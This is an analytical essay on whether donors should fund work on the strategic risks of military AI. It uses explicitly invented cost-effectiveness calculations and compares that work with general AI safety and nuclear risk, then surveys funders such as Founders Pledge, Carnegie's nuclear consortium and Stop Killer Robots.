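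Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explains why this might be so. A field might have ten problems that cost about $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost about $100,000 and ten that cost about $1 million, all equally valuable to solve. If people start with the cheapest, the first ten solutions cost $100,000, the next ten cost $1 million and the last ten cost $10 million, so every tenfold increase in spending buys the same benefit. The argument holds only if there are many separate problems of widely varying difficulty and no single solution is worth far more than the rest. Cotton-Barratt thinks it could also apply to lobbying for a range of related policy changes.

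This describes research on strategic risk fairly well because scholars can choose among dozens of questions, but it is a poor description of a campaign for one treaty, where nearly all the value comes from a single success.

There is some evidence that research in general has diminishing returns. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* reports that doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. However, each doubling now adds far more transistors. By one calculation, in a reply below the Effective Altruism Forum essay *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact*, the number of transistors added per researcher has risen about 58,000-fold. Returns have therefore fallen in percentage terms but risen in absolute terms, which are what matter to donors who count lives.

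Unlike work on chips, work to reduce risk has a ceiling, because nobody can remove more than 100% of a risk. Returns must therefore fall eventually, but we can't tell from this whether they have begun to fall in a field that spends $1 million a year.

### Two fields and $250,000

In a hypothetical example, field A gets $10 million a year, field B gets $1 million, and a donor has $250,000 to add to one of them. If returns are logarithmic and doubling a field's funding solves the same share of each problem, the progress from the gift is proportional to ln 1.025 (about 0.025) in A and ln 1.25 (about 0.223) in B, so the gift produces about nine times as much progress in B. If doubling the funding solves 10% of each problem, the gift solves 3.2% of B's problem or 0.36% of A's.

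Field A is still the better choice if its scale multiplied by its tractability is more than nine times B's. If the two are equally tractable and A's problem is likely to kill 20 times as many people, the donor should give to A, even though A already has ten times as much money as B.

B's advantage also depends on the size of the gift. It is almost exactly tenfold for a gift of $10,000 but only about 3.6-fold for $9 million, because the larger gift would use up B's best opportunities and leave B as crowded as A was.

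The comparison also depends on how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler which found logarithmic returns in mature scientific fields but something closer to a square root in new ones. The study measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors, which may be a poor proxy. If returns in both fields followed a square root, the gift would buy only three times as much progress in B. Returns also diminish at about the square-root rate in one of Cotton-Barratt's own simulations, where people work on all the problems at once because they cannot tell which are easy.

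80,000 Hours counts a tenfold advantage as two points, and it treats a total difference of three points or fewer as a close call. It is reasonably confident in a ranking only when the gap is at least four points, or a factor of 100. A donor therefore learns little from knowing only that one field has a tenth of another's budget.

### Following a single grant

The formula compares fields, but donors fund projects, and a field that looks excellent on average can contain useless ones. Donors can instead multiply the probabilities of each step between a grant and the reduction in risk it aims for. The calculation below does this for a $250,000 grant towards a confidence-building measure, an agreement between rival powers on how to handle incidents involving military AI. The figures are again invented, although the grant is close in size to the $200,000 that the Center for a New American Security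 received for such work on Founders Pledge's initiative.

| Step | Invented figure | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a great-power war within ten years | 2% | 1 in 50 |
| Share of that risk that comes through an AI incident | 5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of those wars that an agreement would avert | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Amount the grant adds to the chance of an agreement | 0.5 percentage points | 1 in 2 million |
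| Deaths in such a war | 100 million | 50 expected deaths averted |

The grant costs $5,000 per expected death averted. This is an average, because the grant will almost certainly save nobody but has a one-in-two-million chance of saving 100 million people.

Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* estimates about a one-in-three chance of a major war in the next 100 years, meaning one at least as large as the Second World War. If the risk is constant, that is about 4% per decade, twice the figure in the table, and the cost per death would fall to about $2,500. But the estimate is a subjective blend of three models. The first uses the historical rate of two major wars per century, which by itself would imply about 18% per decade. The second treats the size of wars as random, with a small chance of an enormous one, and the third assumes that the risk fell substantially after 1945.

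The death toll is also uncertain. Tse says in a talk on great-power conflict that 50 to 80 million people died in the Second World War, so a toll of 100 million implies a somewhat worse war. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* warns that a modern great-power war would probably be the most destructive event in history and could even threaten extinction.

The three figures in the middle have much less evidence behind them. The last of these, the 0.5 percentage points, is perhaps the easiest to get wrong, because a small number sounds modest whatever it implies. This one implies that 200 grants of this size, or $50 million in total, would produce one additional agreement on average. A donor who thinks an additional agreement would cost closer to $500 million would need to multiply the cost per death by ten.

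The true cost per death is about $60 if all four probabilities are three times too low, and $405,000 if they are all three times too high. These extremes are unlikely because they require four errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, and each probability has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the true value, the 90% range for the cost per death is about $560 to $45,000, so the grant could still be either excellent or poor.

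Some of this uncertainty cancels out when a donor compares two grants that address the same danger. Suppose a rival proposal also costs $250,000 and would raise the chance of a weaker agreement by one percentage point, and that this agreement would avert only 4% of these wars. The proposal would avert 40 expected deaths, compared with 50 for the first grant. The chance of war, the part played by AI and the death toll affect both estimates equally, so the donor can be badly wrong about all three and still rank the proposals correctly. This does not help the donor compare either grant with a malaria charity, or even with a grant that addresses a different route to war, such as false alarms in early-warning systems.

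The $5,000 estimate is too low because it leaves out two things. One is counterfactual impact, the difference a grant makes compared with what would have happened without it. If another donor would have paid for the same work two years later, the grant buys only two of the ten years of protection, and the cost per death prevented rises to $25,000. Cotton-Barratt makes the same point about research, where extra money usually brings a discovery forward.

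The other omission is the harm a grant might do. The *Great power conflict report* says that projects in this field often have large downside risks, and it favours those that keep such risks small. For example, an agreement might give naval commanders false confidence, leading them to send more autonomous vessels into disputed waters. If one agreement in four raised the risk by as much as each of the other three lowered it, the expected benefit would halve.

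A donor who has worked through such a chain should not add a bonus for the field being neglected. The field's small budget matters only because it makes a grant more likely to change something, and the 0.5 percentage points should already include that.

### When neglect is a bad sign

A field may have little money because informed people looked at it and saw nothing worth funding. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* considers an extreme case where every donor has the same values and good information. They would move money to wherever it did the most good until an extra dollar did equally well in every funded cause. The unfunded causes would then be the worst ones. Real donors are less informed and disagree more, so a small budget is still some reason to give, but a weaker one than diminishing returns alone would suggest. In the example above, if other donors avoid field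 B because a doubling there solves 1% of the problem rather than 10%, B's ninefold advantage becomes a slight disadvantage.

The essay's answer is to look for causes that are neglected for reasons unrelated to their impact, above all because other people value the results less than the donor does. Strategic risk only partly fits this description. It falls between computer science and military studies, and 80,000 Hours notes that academics tend to neglect work that falls between disciplines. The benefits of preventing a war also go largely to foreigners and future generations, who do not vote or donate. But governments have strong reasons to avoid an accidental war with a nuclear power. If a defence ministry still shows no interest in a cheap safeguard, the donor should find out why before assuming that the obstacle is a lack of money.

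Grantmakers can also exaggerate how much tractability varies. If doubling the resources solves only 1% of a problem, solving 10% takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the money. Few problems are that hard to solve if somebody has a plausible plan. Diplomacy may be an exception, because a single government can refuse to sign a treaty no matter how much campaigners spend, and extra money may then achieve nothing until that government changes.

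### Fields that are too small

Very small fields may have increasing returns. In *A cause can be too neglected*, saulius (2020) draws on his experience with obscure animal welfare problems, such as the treatment of fish used as bait. In such fields, someone has to gather the basic facts, the first employees have no one to learn from, and potential supporters have never heard of the issue. In the discussion that follows, he quotes the philosopher Will MacAskill, who applies the same idea to great-power war. MacAskill thinks returns follow an S-curve, rising at first while people work out where they can contribute and diminishing only later. He notes that people who worry about such wars often can't say what they would do about them, and he takes this as a sign of the early stage.

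This conflicts with Cotton-Barratt's view that returns at the start of a field may be even higher than a logarithmic curve predicts. His model assumes that people can start on the easy problems straight away, while saulius describes what has to happen before they can. Which of them is right about military AI depends on how much existing expertise the field can use. It can draw on experts in nuclear arms control, naval law and crisis diplomacy, so set-up costs should be lower than for baitfish.

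The workshop that the Center for a New American Security held in 2023 with support from Founders Pledge is a fair example. It brought together current and former senior US officials, high-ranking officers and staff from leading AI companies, which a new organisation could hardly have done for the same money. One participant thought that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed and autonomous systems that day than in all the time before it, and Ruhl, who attended, agreed. The field was small in 2023, but some work had already been done, so this is hard to believe literally. Fifty people working for eight hours make 400 hours, or about ten working weeks for one person, and the draft paper that the participants discussed may well have taken longer to write.

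Set-up costs are also a reason to make fewer, larger grants. If a useful team costs $300,000 a year and has only $100,000, a $50,000 grant may achieve nothing, while a $250,000 grant would cover the shortfall. A first grant in an untested field can be worth making just for what the funder learns from it, because the funder may find that the field deserves much more money or none.

Political work has a related problem, because a bill with 49% of the votes does not become law. But when nobody knows how much effort success requires, every extra dollar has some chance of being decisive. If success is about equally likely to require $1 million to $2 million, $2 million to $4 million or $4 million to $8 million, each doubling of spending adds about the same probability of success. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the result is all or nothing. This assumption no longer holds if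 a donor learns that the missing vote belongs to a government that will not change its position.

### What counts as money for the problem

Armed forces spend billions of dollars a year on AI, and some of that money pays for testing and training that could prevent accidents. It is unclear whether a donor should count this as existing funding for the field. Suppose that private donors give $1 million a year and that governments spend $100 million on related safety work. An extra $250,000 raises private spending by 25% but total spending by about 0.25%. If returns are logarithmic, the extra money appears about 90 times as beneficial when government spending is excluded.

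80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort, the money people deliberately spend on the problem, and then lowers the tractability score if others are already solving much of it indirectly. This avoids the discrepancy if the donor applies it consistently. Doubling the private $1 million only raises the total from $101 million to $102 million, so it will solve very little of the problem if official work is a good substitute. A donor makes a mistake by using the small private budget for neglectedness and then judging tractability as though the government's work did not exist.

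Official work is often a poor substitute for philanthropic projects. A ministry may test its own weapons thoroughly and still refuse to pay for a study that criticises its doctrine, or for an unofficial meeting with a rival's former generals. Donors need to know whether officials would pay for the particular project, and the size of the defence budget is weak evidence of that.

Media attention can also mislead donors about how much funding a cause has. In the summary of his 2022 report, Ruhl writes that "killer robots" receive much more media attention than other risks of military AI, and adds "(and funding)". But a short film that millions of people watch can be cheap to make, and volunteers and sympathetic diplomats can keep a campaign in the news for years on a small budget. Only accounts and grant records can show how much money the campaign has.

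Publicity is somewhat relevant, because people are a resource too. 80,000 Hours also scores fields by their full-time staff and active supporters, and uses whichever measure indicates the most resources. But watching a film about slaughterbots doesn't make someone an active supporter. A campaign with thousands of willing volunteers but no money for an organiser may also be an unusually good place for a grant.

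Donors can also mislead themselves by how they define a problem. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, and that a motivated person can exploit this. "Incidents between autonomous ships in the Pacific" has a tiny budget, but its scale includes only the wars that such incidents would cause. A donor who combines that budget with the death toll of all great-power wars makes the grant look far better than it is. In the table above, leaving out the 5% would inflate the result 20-fold, more than enough to cancel a ninefold advantage from neglectedness.

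### Would the money do more in general AI safety?

General AI safety covers research and policy meant to keep advanced AI systems under human control, whoever uses them. The best argument for funding it is the scale of the risk. *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* (Founders Pledge, 2024) argues that highly capable general systems are likely within a couple of decades and possible within a few years, that they could cause catastrophes, and that companies are building them without enough caution. Founders Pledge asks philanthropists to step in where governments and companies have fallen short, and recommends organisations that work on resilience, government capacity, coordination and technical research. The field also has experienced organisations that can use money quickly. MacAskill gave this as a reason to favour AI over great-power war, even though he thought the two might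 be equally important.

The case for funding work on military AI risks is that the field is neglected and perhaps tractable. Founders Pledge suggested in 2023 that policymakers might be more receptive to military AI safety than to general AI safety, because it matters so directly to US national security. This is plausible for measures that protect a country's own forces, such as better testing, but less so for measures that require concessions to China, because national security concerns make policymakers less likely to accept them.

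A rough calculation, again with invented figures, illustrates the disagreement. Suppose that general AI safety gets 100 times as much money as work on the strategic risks of military AI, and that the two are equally tractable. A small gift then does more in general AI safety only if the problem it addresses is more than 100 times larger. In the table above, wars that begin through an AI incident cause 100,000 expected deaths per decade, so general AI safety would have to address a risk of more than 10 million expected deaths per decade. If the risk is that advanced AI kills all eight billion people, a probability of 0.125% per decade, or one in 800, gives 10 million expected deaths.

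Many people who work on AI safety think the risk is far higher than one in 800, so on these assumptions they should give to general AI safety. Someone who thinks such a disaster is nearly impossible should give to work on military AI risks instead. If that work were ten times as tractable, the threshold would rise to 1.25%, which many people in AI safety would still consider low. Donors who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent have a much stronger reason to choose general AI safety. The neglectedness of military AI risks therefore seems unlikely to persuade donors who take the risk of extinction from AI seriously to fund that work instead.

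The risks from great power war and from advanced AI appear to be connected. The *Great power conflict report* concludes that most of the long-term danger from rivalry between major powers comes from failures of cooperation and from new technologies such as advanced AI. A comment on *War between the US and China*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argues that a count of deaths and economic losses leaves out the possibility that fear of war leads states to deploy dangerous technology, or that a war ruins later attempts to govern it. If so, a grant that improves relations between Washington and Beijing may reduce both risks. This is a much stronger argument for funding diplomacy than for funding a technical rule on how uncrewed boats should signal to each other.

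### Or in nuclear risk?

Nuclear weapons would probably cause most of the deaths in the wars that worry these donors, whether or not AI started them. If AI accounts for 5% of the risk of great-power war, as in the table, a measure that works against nuclear escalation from any cause addresses a problem 20 times as large as AI's share. Nuclear work can also help after prevention has failed. A Founders Pledge report on nuclear risk includes a section on reviving "right of boom" thinking, which is about what could still limit a war after the first nuclear explosion. If the work is equally tractable, a small gift to the nuclear field does more good than one to work on military AI, unless the nuclear field has over 20 times as much money.

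The argument for military AI is again that fewer donors fund it. The *Great power conflict report* found that nuclear issues were better funded than emerging technologies, and encouraged donors to support research and diplomacy on emerging technologies. But that report is older than Ruhl's, so the comparison is more than four years old, and a few large donors can change the finances of a small field in much less time. The 5% is also a guess about AI's present share of the risk. If armed forces continue to adopt AI at the current pace, that share may grow, and agreements reached before the systems are widespread may cost less to secure than later ones.

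Many grants span more than one of these fields. A hotline between two militaries can help after a software failure, a collision between ordinary ships or a false nuclear alarm. If an agreement covered the incidents behind 20% of the risk of great-power war, rather than only the 5% that involves AI, the grant in the table would avert 200 expected deaths at $1,250 each. A donor who is unsure how dangerous military AI is should therefore prefer measures that would be useful even if the danger turns out to be small. However, governments are most likely to have broad measures already, and paying for a second hotline that goes unused would do no good.

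## Who pays for what now

No one appears to have published a total for philanthropic spending on the risks of military AI. A donor who wants one has to add up grant announcements and annual reports, which cover different periods and rarely separate military AI from nuclear weapons or from AI in general. Even on a generous count, identifiable grants for the strategic risks of military AI come to less than $2 million a year, and the main treaty campaign spends perhaps $1.4 million.

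### The Founders Pledge fund

The Global Catastrophic Risks Fund gave $1,676,315 to ten projects in 2025, according to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report*. Donors put in $8.25 million that year, and on 3 December the fund had $7,463,410, more than twice the total it had ever granted. Founders Pledge expects to spend most of this money in the coming quarters, though it would last about four and a half years at the 2025 pace.

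Going by their published descriptions, three of the ten projects touch on armed forces' use of AI, and none is mainly about it. The largest of the three, at $400,000, studies how to end a nuclear war, including the possible role of "dead hand" systems and AI agents. The other two add AI to a course for arms-control negotiators ($100,000) and bring the results of a US–China dialogue on AI and national security to American officials ($50,000). Together the three make up a third of the year's grants, but only some of their work concerns military AI. The remaining seven cover subjects such as biosecurity, journalism about AI, and nuclear diplomacy between the United States, Russia and China.

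Ruhl's 2022 report recommended research and confidence-building measures (CBMs). In 2025 the fund spent about $930,000, or 55% of its grants, on six projects for unofficial dialogues, and no grant had a CBM as its stated purpose. This does not contradict the report's advice, since dialogues can lead to CBMs, but a donor who gave to the fund because of the report mostly paid for something other than what it recommended.

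### Nuclear funders after MacArthur

Some of the money relevant to military AI comes from funders of nuclear security, a larger field. One of that field's main donors, the MacArthur Foundation, stopped making nuclear grants in the early 2020s. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, reports that annual philanthropic funding fell from $50 million to $30 million. It warns that people with decades of experience will no longer find jobs in the field, and notes that the film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times the remaining $30 million.

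The loss of MacArthur's funding probably made extra money more useful for a while, since experienced people were available and needed no training. That advantage shrinks as they find other work. MacArthur's reasons for leaving also matter. A foundation that leaves because its interests have changed leaves good projects in need of funding, but if it leaves because it saw few results, other donors should take that as a warning.

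New funders have replaced a small part of the lost money. In June 2025 the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, hosted by the large American foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York, invited proposals of $50,000 to $750,000 (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Call for Proposals*, 2025). The group included Founders Pledge, the grantmaker Longview Philanthropy, the funder PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. It received nearly 500 applications and awarded 12 projects a total of $5.44 million (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards*, 2026). Spread over two years, that is about $2.7 million a year, or 14% of the $20 million a year that the field had lost. Some of it is not new money, because Carnegie already funded nuclear work.

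None of the 12 project titles mentions AI. The closest is a $385,000 project at Perry World House on confidence-building measures, US–China competition and emerging technologies. Founders Pledge co-founded the Consortium, but Carnegie lists it as a supporter of only one project, to which it contributed about $40,000, less than 1% of the round.

The Consortium opened a second round in April 2026, with grants of up to $1 million over three years, and closed it on 29 May. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) names AI among the areas that could become entangled with nuclear forces, so projects on military AI are eligible if they show how they would reduce nuclear risk. The Consortium does not usually prioritise general advocacy campaigns with no clear route to nuclear decision-makers. It planned to announce the winners in late autumn or winter.

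Carnegie also makes its own grants, and it announced $8.2 million for twenty organisations on the same day as the Consortium's awards (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation*, 2026). The two totals may overlap, so adding them could count some grants twice. Longview has a separate nuclear policy fund that focuses particularly on how AI affects nuclear stability, but Longview gives no total for the fund's grants (Longview Philanthropy, *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*).

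### Two large donors to AI safety

Coefficient Giving is probably the largest donor in AI safety, but its spending on military AI is hard to estimate. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it gave the Center for a New American Security $101,187 over a year and a half for a working group of experts from the United States, Russia, China and Europe to investigate confidence-building measures for military AI. The grant page has no date. Open Philanthropy also gave Georgetown University $55 million in 2019 to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which studies AI and national security among many other topics. If even a tenth of that went to the strategic risks of military AI, it would exceed every other grant in this section.

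The Future of Life Institute spent $7.26 million on grants and $8.58 million on its other programmes in 2024, according to its *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. These sums cover all its topics, and the accounts do not list its work against autonomous weapons separately. In September 2024 it made one grant that clearly concerns strategic risk, giving the Federation of American Scientists $1.5 million for an 18-month study of how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological engineering, military autonomy and cyber security (Federation of American Scientists, *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus*, 2024).

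This support may not be steady. The grant was due to end around March 2026. None of the eight grants described in Future of Life Institute's *2025 Grants* is about military AI, although the list is only a selection and gives no amounts. The institute's income also varies a lot. Donors gave it $4.9 million in 2023 and $21.1 million in 2024. In 2025 it did little fundraising and drew on funds it treats as an endowment.

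### The treaty campaign's accounts

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of 301 organisations in 76 countries that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. It became financially independent in August 2025, so the accounts in its *Annual Report 2025* cover five months. In that time it received about 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent about 481,000. At that rate it would spend about 1.15 million francs in a full year, or about $1.4 million at $1.25 to the franc.

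This estimate is rough. It may be too high, because important UN meetings may make autumn an expensive season, or too low, because Mines Action Canada, the charity that used to handle the campaign's money, may still have paid some bills during the transition. Multiplying the five months of income in the same way would be even less reliable, because donors may have paid for 2026 in advance.

Stop Killer Robots passes some of its money on to member groups. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) lists $224,900 in small grants for the year to March 2024, and its *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists $232,280 for the following year. The later grants supported national work in 26 countries as well as regional and thematic projects, so the average project received less than $9,000.

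Most of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' income comes through the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation in Geneva. The foundation runs "sheltered" funds, which let a group of donors support a cause without setting up their own foundation. In 2020 one such fund brought together 20 donors for the campaign, according to the foundation's *“Campaign to Stop Killer Robots” wins the Ypres Peace Prize 2020*. The campaign made finding other donors its priority for 2025, but most of its money that year still came from the foundation.

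The same foundation hosts the Lex International Fund, which runs communications work for treaties that protect people from war. Swiss Philanthropy Foundation's *Presenting the Peace Fund* (2026) introduces Lex to donors alongside Stop Killer Robots and the campaign to abolish nuclear weapons. Lex does not appear to publish a budget.

### The money by option

The table sorts the identifiable money into the six options. Several grants would fit in more than one row.

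| Option | Who paid for what | Amount | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on strategic risk | Future of Life Institute, for a study of AI and global risks | $1.5 million | 18 months from September 2024 | Federation of American Scientists |
| Research on strategic risk | Founders Pledge, for research on ending a nuclear war | $400,000 | 2025 | Founders Pledge |
| Confidence-building measures | Open Philanthropy, for a working group on military AI | $101,187 | 18 months, undated | Open Philanthropy |
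| Confidence-building measures | Founders Pledge and Zukunft Bewahren, for an agreement on autonomous incidents | $200,000 | 2023 | Founders Pledge |
| Confidence-building measures | Consortium members, for Perry World House | $385,000 | Announced January 2026 | Carnegie Corporation of New York |
| Track II dialogue | Founders Pledge, for six projects, mostly on nuclear weapons or advanced AI | About $930,000 | 2025 | Founders Pledge |
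| Treaty campaigns | Various donors, for Stop Killer Robots' spending | CHF 481,000 | August to December 2025 | Stop Killer Robots |
| Treaty campaigns | Various donors, for Lex International | Unknown | – | – |
| Training | Founders Pledge, for AI in an arms-control course | $100,000 | 2025 | Founders Pledge |
| National rules | No separate grant identified | Unknown | – | – |

The table is far from complete. It includes funders that publish individual grants but omits anonymous donors, gifts from governments to think tanks, and large grants to institutes with broad remits, such as the one in Georgetown. It also omits what organisations spend from their general budgets. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International help run Stop Killer Robots, for example, but the salaries of their own experts would not appear in the campaign's accounts. This probably also explains why the row for national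 rules is empty. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, publishes work on how the Pentagon buys AI, but the table would not list the institute's general donors as funders of military AI policy.

### Do campaigns get more than strategic work?

Ruhl claims that "killer robots" receive more funding than the other risks of military AI. Whether the figures support this depends on what counts as strategic work.

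A generous count includes the whole study by the Federation of American Scientists ($1 million a year), the three Founders Pledge projects that touch on military AI ($550,000), and half of the award to Perry World House ($190,000), assuming the award lasts two years. The total is about $1.7 million a year, slightly more than the $1.4 million that Stop Killer Robots seems to spend. A strict count includes only the quarter of the federation's study that deals with military autonomy, which is $250,000. Stop Killer Robots seems to spend nearly six times that amount.

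Ruhl may well have been right when he wrote, because the federation's grant came two years later and accounts for more than half of the generous count. The balance may have shifted again since that grant was due to end. Still, the campaign has little money on any of these counts, about as much as a medium-sized project at a Washington think tank, and it is spread over dozens of countries.

Even the sixfold gap would tell a donor little, because by the standards of 80,000 Hours a modest difference in scale or tractability could outweigh it. The line between the two kinds of work is also less clear than it was in 2022. In 2025 Stop Killer Robots extended its mandate to AI targeting and decision-support systems, and one of its small grants helped a Finnish group publish a paper on the effects of an autonomous arms race.

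### What looks neglected depends on the count

Identifiable grants for work on AI in nuclear command amount to part of one project, but narrow topics nearly always look neglected, and nuclear security as a whole still gets about $30 million a year. The right figure to use depends on how easily experts can move between topics. A nuclear specialist at a think tank can probably start work on AI within months, so the larger figure includes considerable capacity that the smaller one leaves out.

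Of the roughly $869,000 in grants to the Center for a New American Security mentioned so far, only about $301,000 was for military AI. The rest went to a dialogue on civilian AI governance in Northeast Asia and a study of Russian opportunism in a nuclear crisis. All of Stop Killer Robots' money goes to its work on autonomous weapons, but it relies heavily on the Swiss Philanthropy Foundation. If the foundation stopped paying and nobody else stepped in, the surplus in the campaign's 2025 accounts would last less than eight months.

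If government money counts, private donors provide only a tiny share of the total. The Belfer Center estimates that worldwide military spending on AI was $9.2 billion in 2023, more than 5,000 times the generous count of philanthropic money for strategic work. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon's annual budget has reached $1 trillion for 2026, up more than 13% in a year, and that contracts for companies that specialise in AI are growing rapidly. Neither figure separates spending on safety from purchases of new systems. If 1% of the $9.2 billion paid for testing that makes accidents less likely, that would be $92 million, more than 50 times the philanthropic total.

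Most of the $9.2 billion buys the systems that cause the concern, so the total does not measure spending to reduce the risk. At that scale, donors cannot pay for a meaningful share of the testing that armed forces need, so their grants have to change how governments spend their own money.

The strongest argument that money is short comes from the applications funders turn away. The Consortium accepted about one application in 40. Longview Philanthropy says the first round drew over $68 million in promising proposals, more than $62 million of which that round did not fund. At the average award size, $68 million would pay for about 150 projects.

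But the number of applications also depends on how easy it is to apply, and the second call asked for answers of 50 to 200 words. The funder decides what counts as promising, and Longview makes the claim on a page that invites support for its own nuclear fund. Some of the rejected projects will have found money elsewhere. Above all, the proposals were about nuclear danger in general, and nothing published so far shows how many concerned AI.

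At the end of 2025, the Founders Pledge fund held more unspent money than the Consortium gave out in its whole first round. Timing may partly explain this, since applications were due in July and the fund raised much of its money late in the year. If timing does not explain it, Founders Pledge must have judged most of the promising proposals worse than what it could fund later, or lacked the staff to assess them. Good projects or experienced grantmakers would then be scarcer than money, and another donation would do less than one would expect from the rejection rate.

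### Pooled funds and direct grants

A pooled fund collects money from many donors and lets its managers choose the grants. This suits donors who don't have time to find out which former officials can get a meeting in Beijing, or whether a think tank's last project changed anything. Managers can also combine small gifts into grants large enough to employ a team. Founders Pledge pays its fund's running costs from other sources, so each donation goes entirely to grants.

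A donor to the Founders Pledge fund gives up control over what the money supports and when it is spent. At most 33% of the money the fund granted in 2025 went to projects that touch on military AI. A gift of $250,000 in December would have added about 3% to the fund's unspent money, so it might have paid for one more project a year or more later.

Longview Philanthropy has stopped accepting donations to the fund it launched for the general public in August 2022. More than 2,000 donors helped the fund grant over $3.5 million for work on AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. Longview's *Emerging Challenges Fund* explains that a public fund across several causes needs sustained attention, and that Longview is better at advising major donors. It refers the public to another fund but says Longview has not evaluated that fund in depth.

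Each member of the Consortium decides which projects to support and signs its own grant agreements, although Founders Pledge describes the Consortium as pooling resources. The members share an application process but do not need to reach a consensus. Carnegie, for example, is the only member listed for a $450,000 project on modelling nuclear dangers. A donation to one member therefore does not help fund all 12 projects.

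A direct grant gives the donor more control. The $200,000 for the 2023 work on autonomous incidents paid for a workshop on a specific idea, which giving to a general fund would not have guaranteed. But the donor has to check the people and the plan, and find out whether a fund would have paid anyway. If so, the direct grant is in effect a donation to the fund, because it mostly frees the fund's money for its next choice.

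Small donors will usually do better giving through a pooled fund, because vetting projects themselves would cost too much relative to the gift. A donor with $250,000 and a firm view about military AI has more reason to give directly, since most of a pooled gift would currently go to other causes. Zukunft Bewahren took an intermediate approach in 2023, using advice from Founders Pledge but funding one particular project itself.

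### Founders Pledge's two roles

Founders Pledge argued that strategic risk deserves more money, and it runs a fund for such work. Ruhl wrote the 2022 report, co-led the fund in 2025 and part of 2026, and helped develop its largest grant of 2025 from his own research on limiting nuclear wars. A grantmaker in this position knows the subject unusually well but may be slow to notice that an idea is failing.

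Founders Pledge has a conflict of interest because its reputation and future donations depend on people believing that the grants work, although it is a charity and takes no fee from the fund. In his 2026 essay, Lerner of Founders Pledge calls the Biden–Xi commitment on nuclear launch the product of years of patient and often boring work, but he offers no evidence that the presidents would have acted differently without the dialogues his organisation funded.

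Other organisations in the field do the same. Stop Killer Robots attributes the 164 votes for a UN resolution in 2023 to the combined efforts of its campaigners, though many of those states might have voted for it without lobbying. On a page asking for support, Longview writes that the three kinds of work its nuclear fund supports have strong track records. A donor who discounts Founders Pledge's account of its own success should discount these claims by a similar amount.

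A funder's spending can be better evidence than its claims. Longview said it closed a popular fund because its strengths lay elsewhere, and that explanation is fairly credible because Longview gave something up by admitting it. Founders Pledge had every reason to fund work on military AI, but in 2025 it chose projects that were mostly about other things. This may mean that its priorities had changed or that it found few good proposals on the subject. A prospective donor should ask which it was, and ask to see the predictions the managers wrote before making each grant.

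## Research on strategic risk

A research grant mostly pays for people's time. The second call that Carnegie Corporation of New York published for the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers includes a sample budget with $60,000 for a year of a researcher's salary, and it caps overheads at 15%. At those rates, $400,000 pays for nearly six years of one person's work, though senior experts cost more and some of the money goes to travel and meetings. The research lowers the risk of war only if someone in a government or an armed force acts differently because of it.

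### From a question to a decision

Research on strategic risk starts with a question, such as whether officers would notice a false alarm from an AI system. Researchers then run a study or a wargame, a simulated conflict in which people play the commanders and leaders. They or others turn the results into a usable proposal, such as a test that software must pass before it handles warning data. Finally, an official adopts the proposal as an order, a budget item or a position in talks with a rival.

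Nobody seems to have counted how many projects stop at each step, although Carnegie Corporation of New York alone has made more than 620 nuclear grants since 1983, enough for a useful count. Judging by recent projects, most end after completing a study, either because the recommendations are too general to use or because no official adopts them.

The Future of Life Institute's $1.5 million grant to the Federation of American Scientists illustrates the first problem. The money helped pay for a workshop and a report on AI and nuclear risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), with a summit planned for May. The summary of the federation's *Converging Risks*, which draws on the whole series of meetings, recommends independent review, audit logs and human-factors testing (tests of how people use a system) for military decision support. These recommendations are sensible, but an official would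 still have to work out which systems to test, who should review them and what counts as passing.

The European Leadership Network sees the same gap. Its *Firebreaks* project starts from the view that a decade of analysis has already explored how AI could cause accidental escalation, and the network promises specific options instead. It has an interest in this view, which supports the case for its own project.

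Even a specific, well-researched proposal needs an official with time to consider it. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control at the US National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that people working on nuclear weapons asked why they needed to discuss AI when they had so many other problems, such as deciding how many weapons the country needs.

Adoption can also take years. The UN's disarmament research institute published a paper on AI in military decision-making in 2020, but governments' multilateral talks on military AI dealt only with autonomous weapons until late 2024, when the General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI more broadly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and Its Implications for International Peace*, by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues at the institute, gives much of the credit to summits and a political declaration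 outside the UN. It also says that the institute helped to shape the discussions, which may be true but is hard to check.

A donor can pay for each step separately. Finding good questions can be cheap. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, interviewed 32 experts for *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which lists three risks and three opportunities. Studies usually cost more, especially if they involve wargames. The Atlantic Council's project on escalation, which includes a series of wargames, costs $680,000. Writing a usable proposal requires people who have drafted policy before, and sometimes lawyers or engineers. At the last step, a donor can fund briefings for officials or keep a small team employed until a government is interested. Longview Philanthropy aims to have proposals "on the shelf" for when that happens.

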